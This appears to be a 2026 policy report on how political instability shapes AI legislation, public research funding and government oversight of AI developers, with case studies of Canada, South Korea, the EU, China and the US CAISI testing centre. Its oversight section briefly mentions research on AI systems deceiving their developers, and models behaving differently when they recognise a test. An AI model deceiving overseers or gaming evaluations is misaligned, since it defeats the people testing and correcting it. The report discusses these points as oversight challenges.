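AI also had little effect on which candidates people voted for. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters in a post-election poll said AI drove their vote, the lowest of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when pollsters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

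Legislators can easily neglect AI laws that many voters want but few consider a priority, because few voters will punish inaction. Technology companies and investors care much more, and a well-funded minority can often outweigh a large majority on a low-priority issue. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in support at its launch in 2025, and its groups later backed candidates from both parties.

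### Where populists stand on AI

Populists disagree on who the corrupt elite is in a dispute about AI. It could be technology billionaires or the officials who want to regulate them.

Trump has resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China, but other Republican populists see AI companies as the problem. Senator Josh Hawley has sponsored bills with Democrats to test advanced AI and to restrict children's use of chatbots, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon campaigned against letting Congress override state AI laws.

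The American left is similarly divided. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. Trapnell reports that Sherrod Brown, an economic populist, won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that a national ban would be a mistake because some regions want the investment. Voters do not seem to split by party on this question. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School noted little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

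In September 2025, Italy's government passed one of the first national AI laws in the EU. The government is led by Brothers of Italy, which political scientists usually class as a right-wing populist party. The law created a prison sentence for people who cause harm with deepfakes and required parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. IT-Online reports a Pew finding that Europeans who support right-wing populist parties trust the EU less than others do to regulate AI, and trust the United States more than others do.

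A populist government can therefore regulate AI or refuse to. Populism may have more effect on what kind of law politicians offer than on whether they offer one. In Bellodi and colleagues' theory, distrustful voters prefer promises that are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a town has banned data centres, but few people can judge whether an agency is testing AI models competently. If the theory is right, populist pressure will tend to produce bans and moratoria much more than laws that give experts discretion.

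### What a bill has to get through

Even a popular AI bill can fail at several points, and political instability affects each of them differently.

Legislatures have limited time, and suspending parliament or calling an early election stops all their work at once. In many countries, unfinished bills then lapse and have to start again. Ordinary elections also take time away from lawmaking. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

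Whoever drafts an AI law has to define which systems it covers, in wording that will hold up in court. Few officials understand both legislation and AI models. If a new minister starts over, or a new leader forces out experienced officials, as Italy's populist mayors did, the work can be lost. A crisis does much less harm to a bill that officials have already finished.

To pass an AI bill, minority and coalition governments need votes from parties that may soon be fighting an election against them. Members of those parties can therefore use the bill as a bargaining chip even if they have no strong view on AI. If the parties already agree on the text, it matters much less which of them is in office.

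A veto point is a stage where one person or body can stop a bill that has majority support. Presidents, second chambers and constitutional courts often have this power. Political turmoil can change who holds a veto without removing it, as when an acting president takes over.

Most AI laws leave thresholds, technical standards and the choice of regulator to implementing rules written later. These rules can take years to write, so a law that one government passes often starts to apply to companies under another. If the new government opposes the law, it can weaken it by delaying the rules, without repealing it.

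### Canada and South Korea: two governments break down

In June 2022 Canada's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have placed duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, and parliament was suspended until March. The suspension ended the parliamentary session, so the bill lapsed.

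The suspension ended a bill that had spent about two and a half years in parliament without getting past committee in the House of Commons. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and after widespread criticism ministers proposed extensive amendments in late 2023. Committee members then stalled on the privacy half of the bill. The Liberals had no majority, and from September 2024 a dispute over government documents took up most of the House's time.

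The bill died when the government broke down, and the Liberals did not revive it after winning the April 2025 election because their priorities had changed. The new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

South Korea's crisis was much worse. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly voted it down within hours. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December and the acting president, Han Duck-soo, on 27 December. Between the two impeachments, on 26 December, nearly every member present voted for the AI Basic Act.

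Most of the work on the act was already complete when martial law was declared. Legislators had merged 19 bills into one, and the responsible committee had approved the result a week earlier, in late November. The act also had broad appeal. It supports the AI industry, requires companies to label AI-generated content and sets safety duties for the largest models, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

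The executive also kept its veto power through the crisis. Han had rejected six other bills a week before the vote, so the executive could have blocked the AI act, but nobody in power wanted to. The act took effect in January 2026, after officials had spent a year writing the detailed rules, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

The two countries' constitutions help explain why their bills met different ends. A Canadian prime minister can ask for parliament to be suspended while it is considering the government's bills. South Korea's Assembly sits for a fixed term and continues even if the president loses office. Slow bills can still fail when a scheduled election ends that term, as an earlier Korean AI bill did in May 2024, a calmer period.

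### The EU and China: legislating from a stable position

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. National politics was often turbulent in between. Spain chaired the negotiations between member states in the second half of 2023, and an inconclusive election left it with a caretaker government for most of that time. Negotiators still reached a deal that December. The EU divides lawmaking among many governments, a permanent civil service and a separately elected parliament, so the fall of one national government rarely stops a law.

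Disagreement over what the EU's AI Act should require was a greater threat to its passage. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models, which put the whole law at risk for several weeks. The final text kept binding rules, but most were lighter for all except the most powerful models.

The law proved harder to implement than to pass. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline.

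Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and many member states had been slow to appoint regulators. Businesses had also lobbied for relief, and European leaders had become more worried about falling behind the United States and China. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from a lack of administrative capacity and how much from a change of mind, since governments that already want to wait can cite unfinished standards as the reason. Political instability does not seem to have been the main cause of either.

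China has moved faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. After companies and academics objected to the draft, the regulator relaxed several requirements. For example, the draft required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve it.

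Comparing this timetable directly with the EU's would be unfair because China's agencies issued administrative rules, which need no vote in a legislature. China has been much slower to write a general AI law. The government put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025.

American presidents can act quickly on AI without Congress. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. China's leaders can also reverse their rules, but no rival party can win an election and do so. Political stability may therefore affect how long companies can expect AI rules to last more than how quickly a government can write them.

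### The United States: many bills and a dispute over preemption

Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, describes broader willingness to regulate AI development but no quick way forward. News From The States (2026) reported in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that by the end of September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a relatively weak one on electricity costs.

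The main sticking point has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. AI companies prefer one set of rules to fifty. Critics object to giving up state protections, especially if the federal law replacing them is weak.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision, after opposition from Democrats, Republican governors and populists on the right. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can order this without Congress, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law.

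In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a compromise draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The bargain is difficult because many Democrats and some populist Republicans oppose a bill with preemption, while much of the industry and the White House won't support one without it.

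States have legislated in the meantime. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes developers of the largest models publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then, like the EU, postponed it. California's law covers most of the companies that a federal law would, because the leading developers operate nationwide and several are based in California. But a state cannot set export controls or negotiate with China, and it has to defend its laws in court if the federal government sues.

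Elections and a 43-day funding lapse in late 2025 disrupted Congress's work but left it plenty of time to pass an AI law. The main obstacles are the many points at which a bill can be blocked and the lack of agreement on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, even though most supporters of both parties want the government to do more.

### What five cases can establish

| | Political conditions | Agreement between parties | Readiness to implement | Result |
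|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | Minority government, then resignation | Weak | Low: key terms left to regulations | Bill died |
| **South Korea** | President and acting president impeached | Strong | Fairly high: detailed rules within a year | Act in force |
| **EU** | Stable institutions, some unstable members | Broad, after a late dispute | Low: standards and regulators late | Act in force, main duties postponed |
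| **China** | Stable one-party rule | No competing parties | High: agencies wrote their own rules | Rules in force, no general AI law |
| **United States** | Stable constitution, frequent changes of party control | Weak on preemption | Mostly untested | No general federal law, many state laws |

South Korea passed an AI law during a political crisis, so such a crisis does not make passage impossible. The EU's experience shows that stable institutions do not guarantee that a law will apply on time. Canada's AI bill died when the government broke down, which shows one way a breakdown can kill legislation, though the bill might have failed anyway.

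The cases cannot show how much stability matters on average. Even if stability, polarisation, consensus and administrative readiness each had only two levels, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The factors also tend to occur together. South Korea had both consensus and a finished text, so this case alone cannot show which of them got the act through the crisis. The countries differ in other ways too, and people discuss these five because something notable happened in them. Legislatures where AI bills failed with little notice rarely appear in such comparisons.

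None of the five suffered state collapse or regime breakdown, although South Korea came close to a breakdown. They are therefore evidence only about political turmoil under a constitution that holds. A better study would follow hundreds of AI bills in many countries and compare bills that had reached the same stage, according to whether the government fell or survived. For now, judging from a handful of examples, cross-party agreement and a finished text seem to protect an AI bill better than a secure government does.

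### Congress in December 2026

Congress has passed narrow laws that touch on AI, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. It has not passed a general law on advanced AI. Bills not enacted before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to remain after the election but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more sceptical of strict rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono points out that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation,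 and sees an opportunity for a modest law.

A modest federal AI law is possible, but the president's veto power does not make it likely. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats cannot impose a strict law without many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. But Democrats can refuse to pass a light law that preempts state rules, and they have little reason to accept one while states keep legislating. A stalemate would leave state laws in force.

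The election also strengthened the states' position in that bargain. According to Bonatesta, Democrats will hold most of the country's state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. Republican states including Texas and Utah have also passed AI laws, so the number of state laws will probably keep growing whatever Congress does.

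## Public money for AI research in unstable politics

Congress can go for years without passing a general AI law, but it has to fund the government's research agencies every year. Political conflict can therefore disrupt AI research even when nobody is trying to regulate AI. The United States has the most detailed recent record of such disruption, because reporters and a largely volunteer group called Grant Witness have tracked its research grants since 2025.

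### How research money reaches a laboratory

The US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress then sets the amounts in appropriations laws, and the White House budget office releases the money to agencies in instalments. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most fields outside medicine, invites proposals, has experts review them and awards grants. When NSF awards a grant, it "obligates" the money, or legally commits to pay it. Projects usually last several years, and NSF funds some one year at a time.

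| Stage | Who controls it | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | President | A new president with other priorities |
| Appropriation | Congress, subject to a veto | A missed deadline |
| Release of the money | White House budget office | Delay, or cancellation of approved money |
| Award of grants | Agency | A freeze, or new rules for choosing projects |
| Spending over several years | Agency and university | Suspension or cancellation of a grant |

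If Congress misses the October funding deadline, it can pass a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level. If it passes nothing, agencies without money have to stop most of their work. NSF has some protection because it has two years to spend its research appropriations, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026).

Presidents can sometimes cancel money that Congress has approved. In September 2026 Trump used a rare power to cancel nearly $1 billion, mostly from programmes for refugees and migrant children, according to PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026). Research has lost money in a different way. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports that Congress labelled $234 million of NSF's 2025 construction budget as emergency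 funding, and that Trump cancelled it after deciding it was not for an emergency.

### Who pays for what

Private companies pay for nearly all development of advanced AI. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", November 2026). That would cover almost 1,400 years of spending at the $655 million the US National Science Foundation requested for AI in 2027.

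This exaggerates the gap in research funding, since Anthropic's commitments run for years and much of the computing will serve paying customers. But if the company spread the money over ten years and spent only a tenth of it on research, that would still be about $9 billion a year, slightly more than NSF's budget for all fields of science.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's request for AI, 2027 | $0.66 billion | One year of research, training and infrastructure |
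| White House pledge for AI in science, July 2026 | $5 billion | Awards, data and facilities from several agencies |
| Federal AI contracts | $7.2 billion obligated | Purchases, mainly by the Defense Department |
| Anthropic's future commitments | $895 billion | Several years, mostly computing |
| Worldwide AI spending, 2026 | $2,520 billion | One year, including products that businesses buy |

The figures for contracts and worldwide spending come from Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). It also reports that the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the contracts' potential value. A government can therefore spend heavily on AI while paying for little public research.

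Public money still matters for work that benefits many people but earns little for whoever pays for it. Academic research is the largest example. Universities publish methods that competitors can use and train people whom companies later hire. *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from the AAU, which lobbies for research universities, puts NSF's spending on AI researchers and infrastructure at $700 million a year.

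University researchers also need computers that few departments can afford. In 2024 NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives them access to computing, data and models from agencies and companies. NSF launched an operations centre in September 2026 to expand that access (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Its call for proposals to run such a centre was worth $35 million, according to Granted AI's *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the centre is meant to run the resource rather than buy all of its computers, but the gap suggests how much Congress would still have to provide.

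Measurement science is another case, because every developer benefits from reliable ways to compare AI systems but none has much reason to pay for tests that its competitors can use and its customers will trust. In the United States, this work belongs largely to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the government's AI testing centre. According to AIP, NIST's budget rose 2.3% to $1.18 billion in 2026, excluding the outside projects that Congress tells it to fund. Most of that money goes to work unrelated to AI.

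Safety research depends less on the state, since AI companies and philanthropists pay for much of it. Public grants matter most for researchers who want to criticise a company without working for it. These grants have been small. In October 2023 NSF, together with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe AI.

Companies also contribute directly to public projects. NSF is putting $75 million into open AI models for science, and the chipmaker Nvidia is putting in $77 million. Partnerships like this let governments do more with public money, but a company is likely to prefer projects that use its products.

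### What presidents requested and what Congress gave

Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget by more than half, and neither request became law. He requested $3.9 billion for 2026, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. He requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to Zhang (2026) in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*.

| Fiscal year | President's request for NSF | Response in Congress |
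|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4% |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7 billion in the House committee's bill, $8.83 billion in the Senate's draft |

The 2027 amount is still undecided, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026. The two chambers' figures come from Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Republicans control both committees, so the resistance to deep cuts is not only partisan. McKenzie (2026) notes in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the Senate draft also gives NASA's science programmes a modest increase, while House appropriators backed a 17% cut.

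AI legislation is hard to pass because someone can block a bill at many points. The same obstacles tend to keep budgets at last year's amount, since a president who wants a deep cut needs Congress to vote for it. This has protected NSF's total budget better than its plans for spending the money.

Congress also ordered that funding for each NSF directorate (a division covering a group of fields) fall no more than 5% below its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that the six traditional research directorates, which include computer science, nevertheless lost $860 million, or 16%, between 2024 and 2026, and that each lost more than 5%. A newer directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46%. Widder has spent a career arguing for NSF, but the Senate committee similarly complains in its draft report that the administration did not comply with earlier limits on such cuts.

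### Cancelled grants

NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025. By 21 May, its own list had reached 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025) from COSSA, a group of social science associations. Almost half of the grants were in science education. In an early count, Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* listed 85 cancelled grants in computer and information science, about 8% of the total at that point.

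The administration mainly targeted research on diversity and misinformation, but AI projects also lost funding. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on teaching people about AI more than a year before it was due to end. Fiesler received no official explanation and told Miller and Zimmer (2025) of the New York Times, "This is the one that I thought was totally safe".

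Around 1 August 2025 NSF suspended 280 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, with $90 million unspent. Most of the money was in fields such as mathematics, physical science, computing and engineering, according to *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* (Shan, 2025). One $25 million grant supported the university's mathematics institute. Later that month a federal judge ordered NSF to restore the grants, so the suspensions were more an interruption than a permanent loss.

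Totals for the cancelled NSF grants vary because some include money that researchers had already spent. In late August 2025, the database listed 1,552 cancelled grants with about $860 million left to pay, according to Physics Today. By June 2026, amid a new round of cancellations, $762 million remained unpaid on grants that NSF had not reinstated, according to Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026). The cancellations therefore probably cost research closer to $0.8 billion than $1.4 billion, not counting the value of unfinished work.

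People outside the NSF made some of these decisions. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records in which the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, initiated cancellations and the White House also flagged grants. An agency can lose much of its administrative capacity if outsiders decide which projects continue, even if it keeps its budget and experts.

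### The shutdown and the slowdown after it

US federal funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, starting a shutdown that lasted 43 days. During the shutdown, the National Science Foundation (NSF) could make almost no new awards and had to postpone reviewer meetings, although researchers could generally keep spending money from existing grants. Agencies then ran on temporary funding until January 2026, when President Trump signed the full-year funding law that covered NSF.

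NSF did not catch up in fiscal year 2026. It made 6,218 awards, down from 8,647 in 2025 and 10,937 in 2024, and obligated $6.4 billion for research, down from $8.3 billion in 2025. These figures are Grant Witness data from AIP's October newsletter. The 2025 total was already the lowest since 1985, according to AAU.

The shutdown alone does not explain the underspending. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, went through the same shutdown and also started the year slowly, but still spent its whole budget of about $34 billion for outside research. Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the difference shows how important it is for Congress to attach conditions to the money.

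NSF says it carried money over for priorities that match the administration's. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that the White House was holding back $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges. NSF can still spend the money in the following year. The final figures do not support a June statement by Republicans on the House Science Committee that NSF's total funding to that point was "very commensurate" with earlier years.

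The sequence suggests that a short shutdown damages research less than an administration that disagrees with Congress about what to fund. An agency can work through the backlog once Congress votes to end a shutdown, but an administration can slow grants all year without a vote.

### Five billion dollars for AI in science

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, so the pledge looks more like a transfer from other research than an increase.

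The money is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme for using AI in science. It is for grants, datasets and research facilities, so a biologist who needs a large dataset could benefit. Research on how AI systems fail, or on whether tests of them are reliable, is not an obvious fit.

The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects to fund. Kratsios defended the change by saying that fewer proposals now aim for groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF would still award grants on merit. Some economists of science also worry that expert panels are too cautious. But appointees leave when the government changes, so researchers planning a five-year project would have to guess what the next appointees will want.

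### What interruptions do to researchers

The best evidence on interrupted grants comes from medical research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories whose main NIH grant was up for renewal, including some whose renewal came more than 30 days late. It linked university payrolls to tax and census records to follow everyone from professors to students after the funding gap.

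They used a method called difference-in-differences. Let $I$ be the share of people from interrupted laboratories who have no job in the United States, and $C$ the same share for laboratories with continuous funding. The estimated effect is

$$(I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything both groups experienced, such as a recession. The result would be misleading if people in the interrupted laboratories had been more likely to leave anyway.

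In laboratories that relied on a single grant, a funding interruption raised people's chance of having no US job by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40%. Roughly half of these people seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than people from laboratories without an interruption. Students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most.

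These effects followed from delays, which are milder than cancellations. AI researchers would probably respond differently, because many of them can find well-paid work at a company. Universities would then lose researchers in a funding interruption, without any fall in the total amount of AI research. Expertise would still move away from the public institutions that check companies' claims.

Uncertainty about funding can harm research even when no grant is stopped. Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist at Iowa State University, told Zhang that researchers can use their reserves to get through a cut they believe is temporary, but find it harder to justify spending them when they cannot tell whether the cut will last.

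### South Korea cuts and restores

South Korea shows how quickly a government can reverse itself. In June 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered a from-scratch review of research spending and, in a populist attack on scientists, accused "cartels" of dividing the money among themselves. Government research funding fell about 15%, from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion in 2024, though part of the fall came from reclassifying some programmes. Laboratories in the middle of multi-year projects had to accept smaller budgets.

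After protests from researchers, Yoon's government proposed restoring most of the money. The National Assembly passed a 2025 budget with about 29.6 trillion won for research on 10 December 2024, a week after Yoon declared martial law. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency after Yoon's removal, raised the research budget to about 35 trillion won for 2026.

The cut came while Yoon was secure in office, and most of the restored funding survived the worst constitutional crisis in decades. In this case, the president's priorities mattered more than political stability. Stability might still have helped researchers if it had made budgets predictable, but a secure government can also change its spending plans.

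### Whether governments protect AI anyway

Some people would say that political instability matters little for AI research funding, because governments of every kind regard AI as strategic and will protect it. There is good evidence for this. Yoon's plan for 2024 raised AI research spending by a few percent while cutting research spending overall. NSF roughly halved its funding for research on science education in 2025 but refocused what remained on AI, according to Education Week (2025). Trump's 2027 budget request names AI as one of two fields of the highest strategic importance.

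But even that request would have cut NSF's AI funding by 32%, according to Zhang. NSF asked for $655 million for AI, which implies earlier funding of about $960 million. Estimates vary, partly because NSF counts some projects under several topics. AI would have lost about $300 million, but its share of NSF's budget would have risen from roughly a tenth to a sixth, so it was protected only in the sense that it would have been cut less than other fields.

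AI research also draws on fields that are not labelled as AI. The same request would have cut mathematics and physical sciences by 67%, computer science as a whole by 63% and graduate fellowships by 43%. Any of these cuts could take a place from a student who might have worked on the theory of machine learning, and the loss would not appear in a budget table as a cut to AI.

Argentina fits the objection less well. In 2024, President Javier Milei, a libertarian populist, promoted the country to American technology companies as a future AI hub. National spending on science fell by roughly a third that year, after inflation. Milei evidently wanted AI investment but did not think it required much public research, and a government that expects companies to supply its AI can easily reach the same conclusion.

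The objection is therefore strongest for military purchases and for projects that promise national advantage. It is much weaker for independent safety research, measurement and university training, whose benefits come slowly and go mostly to people outside the government that pays for them. Private spending is also least likely to replace public money in these areas.

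## Government oversight of AI developers

Overseeing AI developers costs a government far less than funding research, but it requires a rarer mix of skills and legal powers. Politicians also have more reason to interfere with oversight, since a bad test result can embarrass a company they favour or a policy they have announced.

### What overseeing a developer takes

Officials overseeing an AI developer have to obtain information, test the company's systems, judge the results and compel the company to fix what is wrong. They have to stay independent of companies and politicians throughout. An agency can be good at one of these jobs and unable to do another, because each needs different resources.

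| | Staff | Money | Legal power | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obtain information** | Analysts who know what to ask for | Mostly salaries | To demand documents and incident reports | Internal records and employees |
| **Test systems** | AI engineers, and experts in biology, chemistry and hacking | High, because of computing | To require a model before its release | The model with and without safeguards, ideally during training |
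| **Judge the results** | Senior scientists and risk analysts | Mostly salaries | To set a standard that a model can fail | The company's own test results |
| **Compel a correction** | Lawyers and investigators | Enough for long court cases | To order changes, impose fines or halt work | Proof that the company has complied |
| **Stay independent** | Leaders without a stake in the outcome | A budget that no company or single official controls | Protection from arbitrary dismissal, and a right to publish | Direct contact with legislators and the public |

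Governments struggle to get the information they need because much of what matters happens before a company releases a model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs that they deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model it is running. An outsider who sees only the finished product would miss both kinds of risk.

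Without a legal duty to report, a company can choose which official to inform. When Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, it contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

Testing AI models takes specialists in the subject as well as in AI. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The company Scale AI built it with the US testing centre, which chose the subject (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Experts wrote the questions and others with doctorates reviewed them. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to a widely circulated test. It tested about 30 advanced models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly.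 The best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use.

Someone then has to decide what a score of 67% means. It might be alarming if a novice could not have found the same answers in a textbook, but much less so if the company's safeguards block such questions in the version it sells. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Officials therefore need to set a standard before they see the results, or they will have to negotiate over every bad one. Governments have not agreed on a standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's AI Act, finds continuing disagreement on key definitions and on which developers the rules should cover.

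### The US testing centre

Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST has little power to compel anyone, so the institute relied on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, giving the institute access to major models before and after release.

The institute's first director left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". It continued to test models for hacking skills and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. It also published reports on Chinese models, including one on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's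 models.

In April 2026 the department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but Burns left within days. The White House forced Burns out after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk summarises. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head.

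CAISI's public reports stopped in the meantime. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Later that month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order.

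Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote a letter asking for CAISI to resume publishing research on frontier AI models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that outside researchers and companies build on the centre's findings. He addressed the letter to two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

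Later reporting helps explain the choice. In about April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

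By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. As of November it had no permanent director, still published no reports and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

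### Lost independence or new influence

Critics told the AP that the White House could alter the centre's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. Nobody outside the government can check whether this has happened, because the centre's reports are no longer public. An informal reporting line adds to the difficulty, since no document sets out who may change a conclusion. Burns's removal suggests that the White House was already choosing the centre's leaders partly by their past connections.

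Others expect the move to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A small unit several levels down in the Commerce Department can discover that a model is dangerous and still struggle to get the NSA or the Treasury to act. According to Johnson, the White House has made the centre one of its main ways of deciding which models are a large jump in capability. The centre's staff may also see intelligence about foreign hackers that a standards agency would not.

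Funding has come more slowly. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The law would only set a ceiling on later appropriations.

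OpenAI also wants a stronger centre. In June it proposed making the centre the government's main institution for evaluating advanced models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The same proposal would write several state AI laws into federal law and then preempt the states, which would also give AI companies the single set of rules they want.

The centre can gain influence and lose independence at the same time, so both accounts could be right. So far there is more evidence that it has lost independence. The reports have stopped and two directors have left, while the extra funding is still only proposed. If the centre started publishing again, including findings that embarrassed an American company, the case for the move would look much stronger.

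### Britain and the European Union

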